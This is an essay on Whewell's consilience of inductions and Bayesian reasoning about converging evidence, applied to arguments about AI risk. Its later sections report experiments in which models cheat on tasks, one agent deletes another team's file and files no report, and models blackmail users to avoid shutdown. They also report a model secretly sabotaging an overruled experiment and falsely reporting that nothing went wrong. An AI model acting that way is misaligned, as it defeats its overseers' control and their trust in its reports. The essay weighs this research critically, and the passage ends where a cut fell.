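# Whewell's consilience of inductions and converging evidence in arguments about AI risk

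## What did Whewell mean by a consilience of inductions?

The AI risk hypothesis is that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its defenders offer three kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments start from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power and resources. Experimenters look for such behaviour in existing AI systems. Surveys record how likely experts think a catastrophe is. When all three support the hypothesis, their agreement can look like additional evidence. Few writers on AI risk call this consilience, but the reasoning loosely resembles an idea of that name in the philosophy of science.

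William Whewell (1794–1866), a Cambridge polymath who coined the word "scientist", introduced the term "consilience of inductions" in 1840, in a philosophy of science based on his 1837 history of the sciences. A consilience, literally a "jumping together", occurs when a theory drawn from one class of facts unexpectedly explains a different class. Whewell thought that a theory that did this was certainly true.

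### Induction and the tests of a theory

In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1847), Whewell argued that in an induction the discoverer connects the facts by adding a conception that was in none of them. He objected that the usual account of induction, as collecting cases and generalising from them, leaves out this step, which he thought mattered most. He compared the facts to pearls that will not hang together until someone provides the string.

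Whewell's favourite case was Kepler's work on Mars. Tycho Brahe had already recorded the planet's positions, so Kepler needed no new observations. He supplied the idea of an ellipse, which turned a list of positions into a path. Whewell called this "colligation", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes as binding facts together under a conception so that a general law can express them. The work was slow, and Kepler tried nineteen hypotheses about the motion of Mars before he settled on the ellipse. The step from "Mars moves in an ellipse" to "all planets move in ellipses" was easy by comparison, though logicians since Aristotle had treated that step as the induction proper.

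If the mind supplies the conception that connects the facts, it may supply a wrong one, and a wrong conception can still connect many facts. Whewell therefore needed tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three, which are prediction, consilience and coherence. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, counts a fourth separately, the minimum requirement that a hypothesis fit the facts it was made to explain.

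Prediction concerns new facts of the same kind as the old ones. A law of planetary motion, for example, should give next year's positions as well as last year's. In a famous success in 1846, astronomers found Neptune where Newton's theory had led them to look. Whewell valued such successes highly but did not treat them as proof, because false theories had also made correct predictions. The ancient system of epicycles, in which planets move on circles whose centers move along other circles, predicted eclipses correctly. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could often predict what a new combination of substances would do. Whewell concluded that successful prediction implies "some large portion of truth" in a theory's principles, which is much weaker than implying that the theory is true.

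Consilience requires more than prediction. It occurs, in the 1840 definition that Castellani quotes in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, when an induction from one class of facts "coincides with an Induction, obtained from another different class". The second class must differ in kind from the first, and the theory must cover it without adjustment. Coko recounts how Whewell used code-breaking to explain the difference. Prediction is like working out a key from the visible part of a coded message and then finding that the same key reads the hidden part. Consilience is like two code-breakers working independently on different messages and arriving at the same key.

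Coherence is the same virtue as consilience, seen over time. As scientists extend a true theory to more facts, they add little to it, and what they add fits the original scheme, whereas a false theory needs a new part for each new class of facts. Whewell remarked that coherence and consilience are "hardly different", since a theory that already explains the new facts needs no new parts.

### Gravitation and phlogiston

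Whewell's main example was Newton's theory of gravitation. The argument's force comes from how little Newton had to add at each stage.

To simplify the mathematics, we can treat a planet's orbit round the sun as a circle of radius *r*, completed in time *T*. The planet's acceleration towards the sun is then 4π²*r*/*T*². Kepler's third law states that *T*² is proportional to *r*³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/*r*². The sun's pull is therefore a quarter as strong at twice the distance. Newton showed that the same inverse-square force also accounts for Kepler's other two laws, that the orbits are ellipses and that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Nobody had previously seen any connection among the three laws.

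Jupiter's moons supply a second induction. They orbit a different body from the planets, but their distances and periods also imply a pull towards the centre that weakens with the square of the distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs this step of Newton's reasoning as two separate inferences to the same law, one from the moons and one from the planets.

The theory could easily have failed its next test, which was falling bodies. The Moon is about sixty Earth radii away, so by the inverse-square law the Earth's pull there should be 1/3,600 of its strength at the ground. Distance fallen grows with the square of the time, so in one minute the Moon should drop away from a straight line by as much as a stone falls in one second, roughly sixteen feet. (Whewell writes that the Moon falls this far every second, which must be a slip.) Newton's first calculation gave thirteen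 feet. By Whewell's account, Newton took this as a disproof and put the idea aside, although a man more attached to his theory would have found some excuse for the difference. His figure for the size of the Earth was wrong, and with a better one the numbers agreed.

Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides once we add that the Moon and sun attract the oceans as well as the solid Earth, and attract the nearer water more strongly. It also explains the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that takes about 26,000 years. Astronomers had known about precession since antiquity but couldn't explain it. The axis turns because the sun and Moon pull on the Earth's bulge at the equator. Whewell called this "a most striking and surprizing coincidence", because precession seemed altogether unlike the facts from which the theory had been inferred.

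Each of these steps does assume something, for instance that water attracts and is attracted, but Whewell argued that all the assumptions come down to one, that every piece of matter attracts every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly interprets consilience as a discovery about causes. On this reading, Newton showed that planetary motion, tides and falling bodies, which had seemed to be different kinds of event, belong to one kind because they have the same cause.

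The phlogiston theory, by contrast, needed an extra assumption to survive. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, which gave a plausible single explanation of combustion and the formation of acids. But when they weighed metals, they found that burning made them heavier, although the theory implied that they should lose weight. Some chemists saved the theory by giving phlogiston a "negative weight", or in Whewell's phrase by making it "absolutely light", so that a body would gain weight by losing it. Nothing in the original theory suggested such a property, and its only use was to remove the difficulty. Whewell made the same criticism of the theory that light consists of particles, because each addition its supporters made explained only the facts that had prompted it. They gave the particles "fits" to explain the colours of thin films,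 "sides" to explain polarisation and special forces to explain double refraction in crystals.

### Consilience and convergence of evidence

Scientists and philosophers now often use "consilience" for any agreement between different sources of evidence. Fisch (1985), in *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions*, already found that later writers used the word in a considerably different sense from Whewell's. The looser idea is better called convergence of evidence, which means that several lines of evidence support the same conclusion. A line of evidence is a body of evidence or argument produced by one method.

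The classic example of convergence is an argument for the existence of atoms. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a mole, the chemist's standard amount of a substance. The French physicist Jean Perrin assembled thirteen methods of determining it, based on phenomena as different as radioactivity and the jittering of small grains in a liquid, and their results agreed closely. In *Les Atomes* (1913) Perrin wrote that this agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". If there were no molecules, it is hard to see why such different ways of counting them would agree.

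Castellani classes Perrin's case as an argument from robustness, in which many different and independent means lead to one result. She names two features that distinguish consilience. It needs only a few lines of evidence, whereas Perrin's case gains from having thirteen. The agreement must also be unexpected. A scientist who wants a robust result varies the method on purpose and looks for agreement, so finding it may be impressive without being surprising. Newton, by contrast, did not set out to explain precession when he considered the orbits of the planets.

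The line between consilience and convergence is less sharp in Whewell's own writing. One of the triumphs he credited to the wave theory of light was Thomas Young's calculation of the length of a light wave from the fringes of shadows, which very nearly matched the figure Young had already obtained from the colours of thin films. Young reached one number by two routes, which looks like Perrin's argument with two routes instead of thirteen. Both arguments need routes that could have disagreed, because lines of evidence that rest on the same assumption may agree whether or not the conclusion is true. The distinction still matters for AI risk, because an argument, an experiment and a survey can all favour the same hypothesis, and so converge, even if no theory drawn from one class of facts has been found to explain another.

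Castellani's own example of consilience contains no observations at all. In 1968 physicists began to build what became string theory, as an account of the strong force, which acts on protons and similar particles. Within a few years three lines of work had led to the conclusion that the theory required 26 dimensions of space and time, 22 more than anyone has observed:

- In 1971 Claud Lovelace was trying to remove a fault from one of the theory's calculations. He found that the offending term became harmless, and could stand for a particle, if there were 26 dimensions.
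- Other physicists wanted to rid the theory of "ghosts", states that imply negative probabilities. They proved that no ghosts appear so long as the number of dimensions is at most 26, and 26 was also the number at which a well-behaved set of states covered everything physical.
- In 1973 Goddard, Goldstone, Rebbi and Thorn applied quantum mechanics to a vibrating string. Their method respected special relativity only in 26 dimensions.

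Lovelace had presented his result as a joke, and his audience laughed. People in the field began to take the number seriously after the second result, and the third gave it decisive support. Castellani counts this as consilience because there were few routes to the number and nobody expected them to agree. But she says the phase of work that produced the 26 dimensions ended when string theory was falsified as a theory of the strong force, and that from 1974 physicists reinterpreted it as a theory of all the forces, including gravity.

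Whewell probably would not have accepted this case, since his definition requires classes of facts and here there were only derivations. Castellani allows that one could question how independent the three derivations were, though she adds that critics have raised the same question about Perrin. All three began from the same family of models, so their agreement was good evidence about what follows from those models but could not show that the models describe the strong force.

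### Has a consilient theory ever proved false?

Whewell gave two reasons for trusting consilience. The first was that it was very unlikely to happen by chance: "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence." The second was that, as far as he knew, no consilience in the history of science had ever supported a hypothesis that later turned out to be false.

John Stuart Mill attacked the first reason in his *System of Logic* (1843). He argued that our inability to imagine how a false theory could do so well reflects our habits of mind and has little to do with what is possible. His main objection was that more than one theory can fit the same facts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005), he held that accounting for all the known phenomena is a condition "sometimes fulfilled tolerably well by two conflicting hypotheses",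 and that there are probably many more that we cannot conceive. He applied this objection to the wave theory of light, one of Whewell's two best cases, and refused to call the theory even probable. He also thought it made no difference whether the facts were new or unexpected. An inscription could have been written to have two meanings, for example, and a wrong reading of the visible letters would then fit the hidden ones too.

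Mill's refusal to call the wave theory even probable seems too severe. If fitting the facts never made a hypothesis about unobservable things probable, much of ordinary physics would not be probable either. But his central point is sound, and it reappears in recent work on Perrin. Castellani reports Richard Dawid's argument that the agreement over Avogadro's number makes a convincing case for atoms only if one also has reason to think there is no undiscovered rival explanation.

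The historical reason has held up less well. Coko observes that no number of past successes could establish that a false theory can never achieve consilience, and that both of Whewell's model theories are now known to be, strictly speaking, false. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's gravitational force with the curvature of space and time, which accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had left unexplained. The wave theory of light, as Whewell knew it, needed a medium, the ether. Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887, and Einstein's special relativity made the ether unnecessary in 1905. Whewell had tested his rule on the most successful theories of his day, before they were shown to be false.

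Coko suspects that Whewell's confidence in consilience rested on theology rather than history. Whewell believed that God had made the world according to certain ideas and had planted the beginnings of the same ideas in human minds. If so, a wrong conception could hardly fit two separate classes of facts. Without that belief, Mill's objection about rival hypotheses applies again.

Snyder (2005), in *Confirmation for a Modest Realism*, grants that Whewell was clearly wrong to treat consilience as a guarantee of truth, but defends a more modest claim. She argues that a consilient theory that turns out to be false still gets something right about how nature divides into kinds, and so about which events share a cause. Gravitation supports her view rather well. General relativity gives a different account of what gravity is, but it still treats the tides, the planets and falling stones as effects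 of one cause. Whewell had left some room for this position. He wrote that a good hypothesis often comes with superfluous details, and that the laws of attraction would stand "whatever image we may form to ourselves of their ultimate causes". This allows for giving up the ether, which was part of the image, but not quite for revising Newton's inverse-square law, which was one of the laws themselves and which Einstein's theory keeps only as a very good approximation.

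Snyder's defence has a practical weakness because it sorts the right parts of a theory from the wrong ones in hindsight. Physicists can now say which parts of Newton's theory were right because they can compare it with its successor. An astronomer in 1847 had excellent evidence that the tides and the motions of the planets shared a cause, but the same evidence seemed to support just as strongly the idea of a force acting across empty space.

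## How much should agreement between lines of evidence raise our confidence?

Perrin thought that thirteen agreeing measurements made the existence of molecules almost certain. Such agreement deserves more weight the less likely it would have been if the conclusion were false. We can calculate that weight with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis.

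### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A hypothesis with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, because it is nine times as likely to be false as true. Bayes' rule states that

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Even evidence that looks impressive leaves the odds unchanged if its likelihood ratio is 1.

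In an invented example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 10%. Any one line of evidence has a 60% chance of favouring it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A single favourable line therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%.

How much three favourable lines should raise our confidence depends on how the lines are related. If they are conditionally independent, all three will favour a true hypothesis with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and a false one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The ratio is 27, or 3 × 3 × 3. The odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, which makes the probability of the hypothesis 75%.

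Lines of evidence are conditionally independent if learning one line's result doesn't change the probability of another's, once we suppose the hypothesis true or suppose it false. Such lines can still be correlated. In the example, a line initially has a 24% chance of being favourable. One favourable result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 25%, which raises the chance that the next line will be favourable to 30%. Multiplication is still valid here because the two lines are connected only through the hypothesis. Any other connection between them can make it invalid.

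Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, prove that two conditionally independent lines of evidence that each support a hypothesis must together support it more than either does alone. They also invent a murder case in which the lines are not conditionally independent. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while for the other suspects both figures are 40%. Each clue is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the murderer is from La Jolla, and taken alone it raises the probability that the murderer is from there from 50% to 60%. If the clues were conditionally independent, the two together would raise it to 69%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together are half as likely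 if the murderer is from La Jolla, and they lower the probability to 33%.

The tests for hair and blood in this story share no important assumptions, which is what scientists often mean when they call evidence independent. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common, but it shows that using different methods doesn't guarantee conditional independence.

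### Common sources

A more familiar problem is that a common source, such as a shared assumption, dataset, author or community, can make several lines agree whether or not the hypothesis is true. For example, experts may agree because they formed their opinions by reading the same published arguments. If all three lines in the invented case merely repeat one source, their agreement is no more informative than that source, so the ratio is 3 and the posterior is 25%.

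Biologists ran into this problem with the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. In the 1950s and 1960s they saw it with both electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved by several techniques. Other researchers purified mesosomes and tried to work out their function. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts of sample preparation. Stegenga and Menon explain that the apparently different observations relied on a shared preparation technique.

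A common source can also weaken the case for a true conclusion. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless bacteria into virulent ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight and its response to various enzymes. Critics replied that all six tests used material purified in the same way, and that the chemical tests could miss protein making up as much as 5% of it, so protein might have caused the change. Avery, MacLeod and McCarty were right about DNA, but the critics had found a real weakness in their argument.

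Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods ever rest on entirely separate theories. They consider this overlap harmless if the shared theory is as well established as wave optics. A controversial shared assumption is a problem because it may be false and produce the agreement by itself.

Usually we don't know whether a common source exists. We can add this uncertainty to the example by letting *c* be the probability that all *n* lines repeat one source, and 1 − *c* the probability that they are conditionally independent. When all *n* lines are favourable, the likelihood ratio is

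[0.6*c* + (1 − *c*)0.6ⁿ] / [0.2*c* + (1 − *c*)0.2ⁿ]

The following table sets *c* at 20% and keeps the 10% prior.

| Agreeing lines | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 20% chance of a common source | Posterior with that chance | Probability of a common source after the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 9 | 5.7 | 39% | 45% |
| 3 | 27 | 6.3 | 41% | 68% |
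| 4 | 81 | 5.4 | 38% | 81% |
| 5 | 243 | 4.5 | 33% | 88% |

The possibility of a common source cuts the ratio for three lines from 27 to 6.3. Even a 5% chance of one would roughly halve the ratio, to 13. Three independent lines would very rarely all favour a false hypothesis, whereas a single source behind all three would do so one time in five. So when the hypothesis is false, most cases of agreement come from a common source, even if such sources are rare.

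A fourth agreeing line lowers the ratio. If three lines have agreed and the hypothesis is false, there is an 86% chance that the lines have a common source, in which case the fourth is certain to agree. Overall, the fourth line has an 89% chance of being favourable if the hypothesis is false and only a 76% chance if it is true. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, because it is mainly evidence that the lines have a common source. As more lines agree, the ratio falls back towards 3, the value for a single source.

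Three lines in favour of the hypothesis and one against would support it more strongly than four in favour, because the dissent would show that the lines aren't all repeating one source. The likelihood ratio is then 27 × (0.4/0.8) = 13.5, and the posterior is 60%, compared with 38% for four lines in complete agreement. This assumes that either all the lines share a source or none do. In practice some may share a source while others don't, and one dissent would then be weaker evidence that the other lines are independent.

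### Is varied evidence always better?

Many philosophers of science have held the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of uniform evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

They considered a scientist who tests one consequence of a hypothesis with an instrument that may not work. With probability *r* the instrument is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the facts are. The scientist receives two positive reports, either from one instrument used twice or from two separate instruments with the same *r* and *a*.

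If the consequence is true, a single instrument gives two positive reports with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*². If it is false, only a randomiser can give them, with probability (1 − *r*)*a*². Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for one instrument used twice:

1 + *r* / [(1 − *r*)*a*²]

Two separate instruments are conditionally independent, so we square the ratio for a single report:

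(1 + *r* / [(1 − *r*)*a*])²

Some algebra shows that the second expression is larger exactly when

1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0

The hypothesis makes the consequence more probable, so whichever arrangement better supports the consequence also better supports the hypothesis. Two positive reports are stronger evidence when they come from two instruments rather than one, as long as (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), the chance that an instrument is a randomiser and gives a negative report, is below one half. When *r* and *a* are both 0.5, for example, the likelihood ratio is 9 with two instruments and 5 with one. When both are 0.2, it is about 5.1 with two instruments and 7.25 with one. A randomiser that rarely gives positive reports would hardly ever give two in a row, so a second positive report from the same instrument is good evidence that it works.

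Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can reduce confidence in the hypothesis when one doubtful instrument tests two different consequences. Suppose the instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, gives positive reports at random 80% of the time. Suppose also that each consequence has a 30% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.027 for one positive report and 1.014 for two together. The drop is tiny, but it has the same cause as the drop after the fourth agreeing line. The second report makes it more likely that the instrument gives positive reports regardless of the truth.

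These results depend on how unreliable sources behave. Claveau, in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), treated them as systematically biased instead of random, and the thesis then held when it compared fully independent sources with fully dependent ones. But when Claveau allowed degrees of independence, more independence did not always strengthen confirmation. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), objected that an unreliable source conveys no information in either the random or the biased model, and they modelled reliability differently. Landes and Destercke, in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities* (2025), showed that the thesis has exceptions even for people who express their uncertainty as a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

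The exceptions are real, but they lend little support to arguments that all rest on one doubtful assumption. Repetition helps in Bovens and Hartmann's first case because a randomiser would probably have produced inconsistent results. A mistaken assumption is more like a biased instrument, since it can lead to the same wrong answer every time.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to understand the diversity that scientists look for. On this account, a new line of evidence counts if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier lines could not. We should expect the new result if the hypothesis is true, and expect not to see it if the rival is true.

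Schupbach's main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from a plant moving in water. Brown first suspected their unusual size and shape, but pollen from other plants moved too. A vital force in living matter was another possible cause, but when Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, they also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the time Perrin reviewed the evidence, the best remaining explanation was that the liquid's own molecules were colliding with the particles.

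Many of Brown's experiments were nearly identical, and they weren't conditionally independent. If the molecular explanation is false and some property of pollen causes the motion, then seeing one kind of pollen move makes it much more likely that another kind will. The experiments were still well chosen, because each change ruled out a particular explanation.

Schupbach also calculates how much a hypothesis gains when a test rules out a rival. Suppose the two can't both be true, and the test result is almost certain if the hypothesis is true and almost impossible if the rival is. If the rival had probability *x* just before the test, Schupbach's formula implies that the result multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by at least about 1/(1 − *x*). Ruling out a rival with a probability of 50% therefore at least doubles the probability of the hypothesis, but ruling out one with a probability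 of 5% may raise it by only about a twentieth.

Stegenga and Menon accept that rival explanations can destroy conditional independence, but reply that the condition still guarantees a gain when it holds. That seems right, though they concede that scientists will often be unable to tell whether it holds. Schupbach's test is easier to use because one can ask which explanation a proposed experiment would rule out. In the invented example, the main rival explanation for the three agreeing lines is a common source. A fourth line that might come from the same source would not rule that out, but proof that the original three were independent would raise the ratio from 6.3 to 27 and the posterior from 41% to 75%.

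Schupbach's approach works best when scientists can list the plausible rivals. The movement of Brown's minerals counted against a vital force, but it equally supported any other explanation that would have predicted it, including those nobody had yet thought of, which is Mill's objection to Whewell again. Landes similarly notes in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* that the philosopher Paul Horwich's earlier version of the approach supports the variety-of-evidence thesis only within a relatively narrow domain.

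### Many weak arguments

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended relying on many weak arguments in a post on the web forum LessWrong. While trying to decide whether donors should support work to reduce AI risk, Sinick had looked for one relatively strong argument for or against it. Such an argument depended on judgments about matters like what kind of AI people would build by default, and Sinick's opinions on these kept changing as new evidence came in. Other people's opinions on similarly uncertain questions seemed to hold up better, and Sinick concluded that they were combining many weak arguments and "using the principle of consilience to good effect". Sinick used "consilience" to mean convergence of evidence, which is not Whewell's sense.

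The post's worked example concerned college majors, and its claim was that studying a quantitative subject tends to raise a person's earnings. Sinick gave six arguments:

- Graduates in quantitative subjects earn more on average.
- Well-paid jobs in finance and software require quantitative skills.
- A quantitative degree signals intelligence to employers.
- Quantitative courses give students better practice in testing their beliefs.
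- Conventional wisdom supports the claim.
- Sinick's clever acquaintances, who enjoyed disputing conventional wisdom, had never disputed this part of it.

Each argument had plausible counterarguments. Sinick supposed that each argument had a 50% chance of being defeated, independently of the others. The chance that all six fail is then 0.5⁶, or about 1.5%. Sinick acknowledged that the counterarguments overlapped, and settled on roughly 90% confidence in the claim.

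The same calculation appears in the philosophy of science, where Schupbach attributes it to William Wimsatt. Wimsatt argued in 1981 that if several methods are equally likely to mislead us and fail independently, the chance that they all fail shrinks with every method we add. But 1.5% is only the chance that every argument fails. The claim could still be false if one weak argument survived, or true even if they all failed. To calculate the claim's probability from the arguments, we need a likelihood ratio for each. Six independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 11.4, which would raise a claim's probability from 50% to 92%. Sinick's confidence may therefore have been reasonable, but the 50% figures don't show that it was.

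It is also doubtful that the six arguments are independent. Sinick thought that the conventional wisdom probably came from the observed difference in earnings, which is the first argument. The silence of Sinick's acquaintances, in turn, shows little more than that the conventional wisdom had gone unchallenged. If these three arguments are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all six fail rises to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If instead the six are independent except for a 20% chance that one hidden factor decides them all, the chance is about 11%.

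In a comment on the post, Sinick wrote that when careful use of many weak arguments fails, it is usually because one selection effect is driving them all. Sinick gave the example of an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the project looks good on its merits and impressive people are joining the field. A bubble could produce all four observations.

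Other commenters worried that people easily think of weak arguments for what they already believe, and that people surrounded by supporters of one side hear more of that side's arguments. If someone would have found six supporting arguments whether or not the claim was true, finding them has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a related complaint about another example in the post, in which Sinick gave some credence to the physicist Roger Penrose's unorthodox views on consciousness because great physicists are often right. Yudkowsky replied that one could generate hordes of weak arguments against Penrose, and Sinick agreed that consilience pointed against those views.

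In a follow-up post, Sinick accepted that selection effects and hidden dependence were serious weaknesses, and recommended using strong and weak arguments together. Sinick also suggested asking what the world would look like if a claim were true, deriving four to eight independent predictions, and checking them. This is an improvement because predictions can fail, while people who look for supporting arguments nearly always find some. But it would not have helped the investor. Someone who believed the sector was a good investment would have predicted growth, enthusiastic colleagues and talented recruits, and all three predictions would have come true in a bubble.

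## Do experiments on AI systems independently confirm the theory of AI risk?

The theory that AI systems would seek power is years older than the large language models researchers now test, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. If the models behave as the theory predicts, that meets part of Whewell's requirement, because nobody fitted the theory to their behaviour. The theory must also predict their behaviour better than its rivals do.

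The theory predicts that AI systems will exploit flaws in the objectives their developers give them and that they will seek power. These two predictions need separate treatment because the evidence for them differs so much.

### The evidence in 2023

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) divided the evidence into misalignment and power-seeking, and considered two routes to misalignment. In specification gaming, a system meets its objective as literally specified without doing what its designers wanted. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later.

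Hadshar judged the evidence for specification gaming to be strong. One database held more than 70 examples, including a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, because circling earned more points. The evidence for goal misgeneralization was weaker. In one experiment, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. But nobody could tell whether it had learned a wrong goal or only a bad habit.

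For power-seeking, Hadshar found a strong conceptual argument, supported by some formal proofs, but almost no empirical evidence. Language models had given answers that expressed a desire for power, but they might have been reproducing similar text from their training data. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern. One guessed that those reasons were 60% conceptual arguments and 40% empirical examples, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

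### Do AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives?

The evidence for specification gaming, which testers now usually call reward hacking or cheating, has grown a great deal since then. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and filed no report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

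In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. When the prompt did not mention cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution on the internet. The strictest prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating.

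This prediction easily meets the first half of Whewell's test because it extends a principle from one class of facts to another, from monetary policy to a boat-racing program. The principle, Goodhart's law, comes from economics and holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Hadshar found the same pattern in schools and hospitals.

But this success mainly supports Goodhart's law. An engineer who thinks AI could never endanger humanity would also expect a program trained to maximise a score to find unintended ways of raising it. The likelihood ratio for the AI risk hypothesis is therefore only a little above 1. It exceeds 1 because some arguments for the hypothesis would have lost a premise if systems had done what their designers intended.

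The wide spread in Gray Swan's results is hard to reconcile with any thesis about agents in general. The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, and the lowest belongs to one of the most capable models available. Google's models range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8%. If intelligence and an imperfect objective were enough to produce cheating, we would not expect differences this large. The differences suggest that much depends on how a developer trains a model. This fits Hadshar's more cautious claim that *some* capable systems will develop misaligned goals.

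A low score on one test is also hard to interpret, because the developer may have removed the tendency or the model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. The choice of tasks matters too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark.

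### Do AI systems seek power?

A system that cheats at a boat race is harmless, so the AI risk hypothesis depends more on power-seeking. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which models acted as agents in fictional settings. In some scenarios, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Bostrom had listed self-preservation among the goals that almost any agent would have reason to pursue, so this looks like a successful prediction.

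Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up with new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, a model working as a research agent at a fictional AI lab had objected to an experiment that might stop another model from reporting on its own states, and the project leader had overruled the objection. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although all ten sometimes interfered openly.

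Secret sabotage is worrying, but it is a poor example of power-seeking. Gemini acted on an objection to one experiment and gained no resources or lasting control by doing so.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) objects to the way researchers produce such results. It compares the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

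Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on AI. The blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal, as the experimenters acknowledged. A study of cheating at chess used a definition of "hack" that included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. In other experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task at all costs and to let itself be shut down, and treated wavering between them as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way if it was told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

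If experimenters rewrite a scenario until some model misbehaves, they will probably find misbehaviour whether or not models are generally prone to it. Lynch and colleagues say that they searched for interesting failures, and warn against ranking models by their rates of misbehaviour. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the experiment secretly, so the search didn't guarantee that a model would misbehave. Such experiments are good evidence that a behaviour is possible but weak evidence about how common it is.

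The theory and the blackmail result may also share a source. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's view that the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, writing about dangerous AI helped to cause the behaviour that researchers then cited as evidence of danger. A model that resorts to blackmail because it was trained on such text could still do harm, but its behaviour would not show that agents with very different goals converge on self-preservation.

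### Behaviour that nobody set out to elicit

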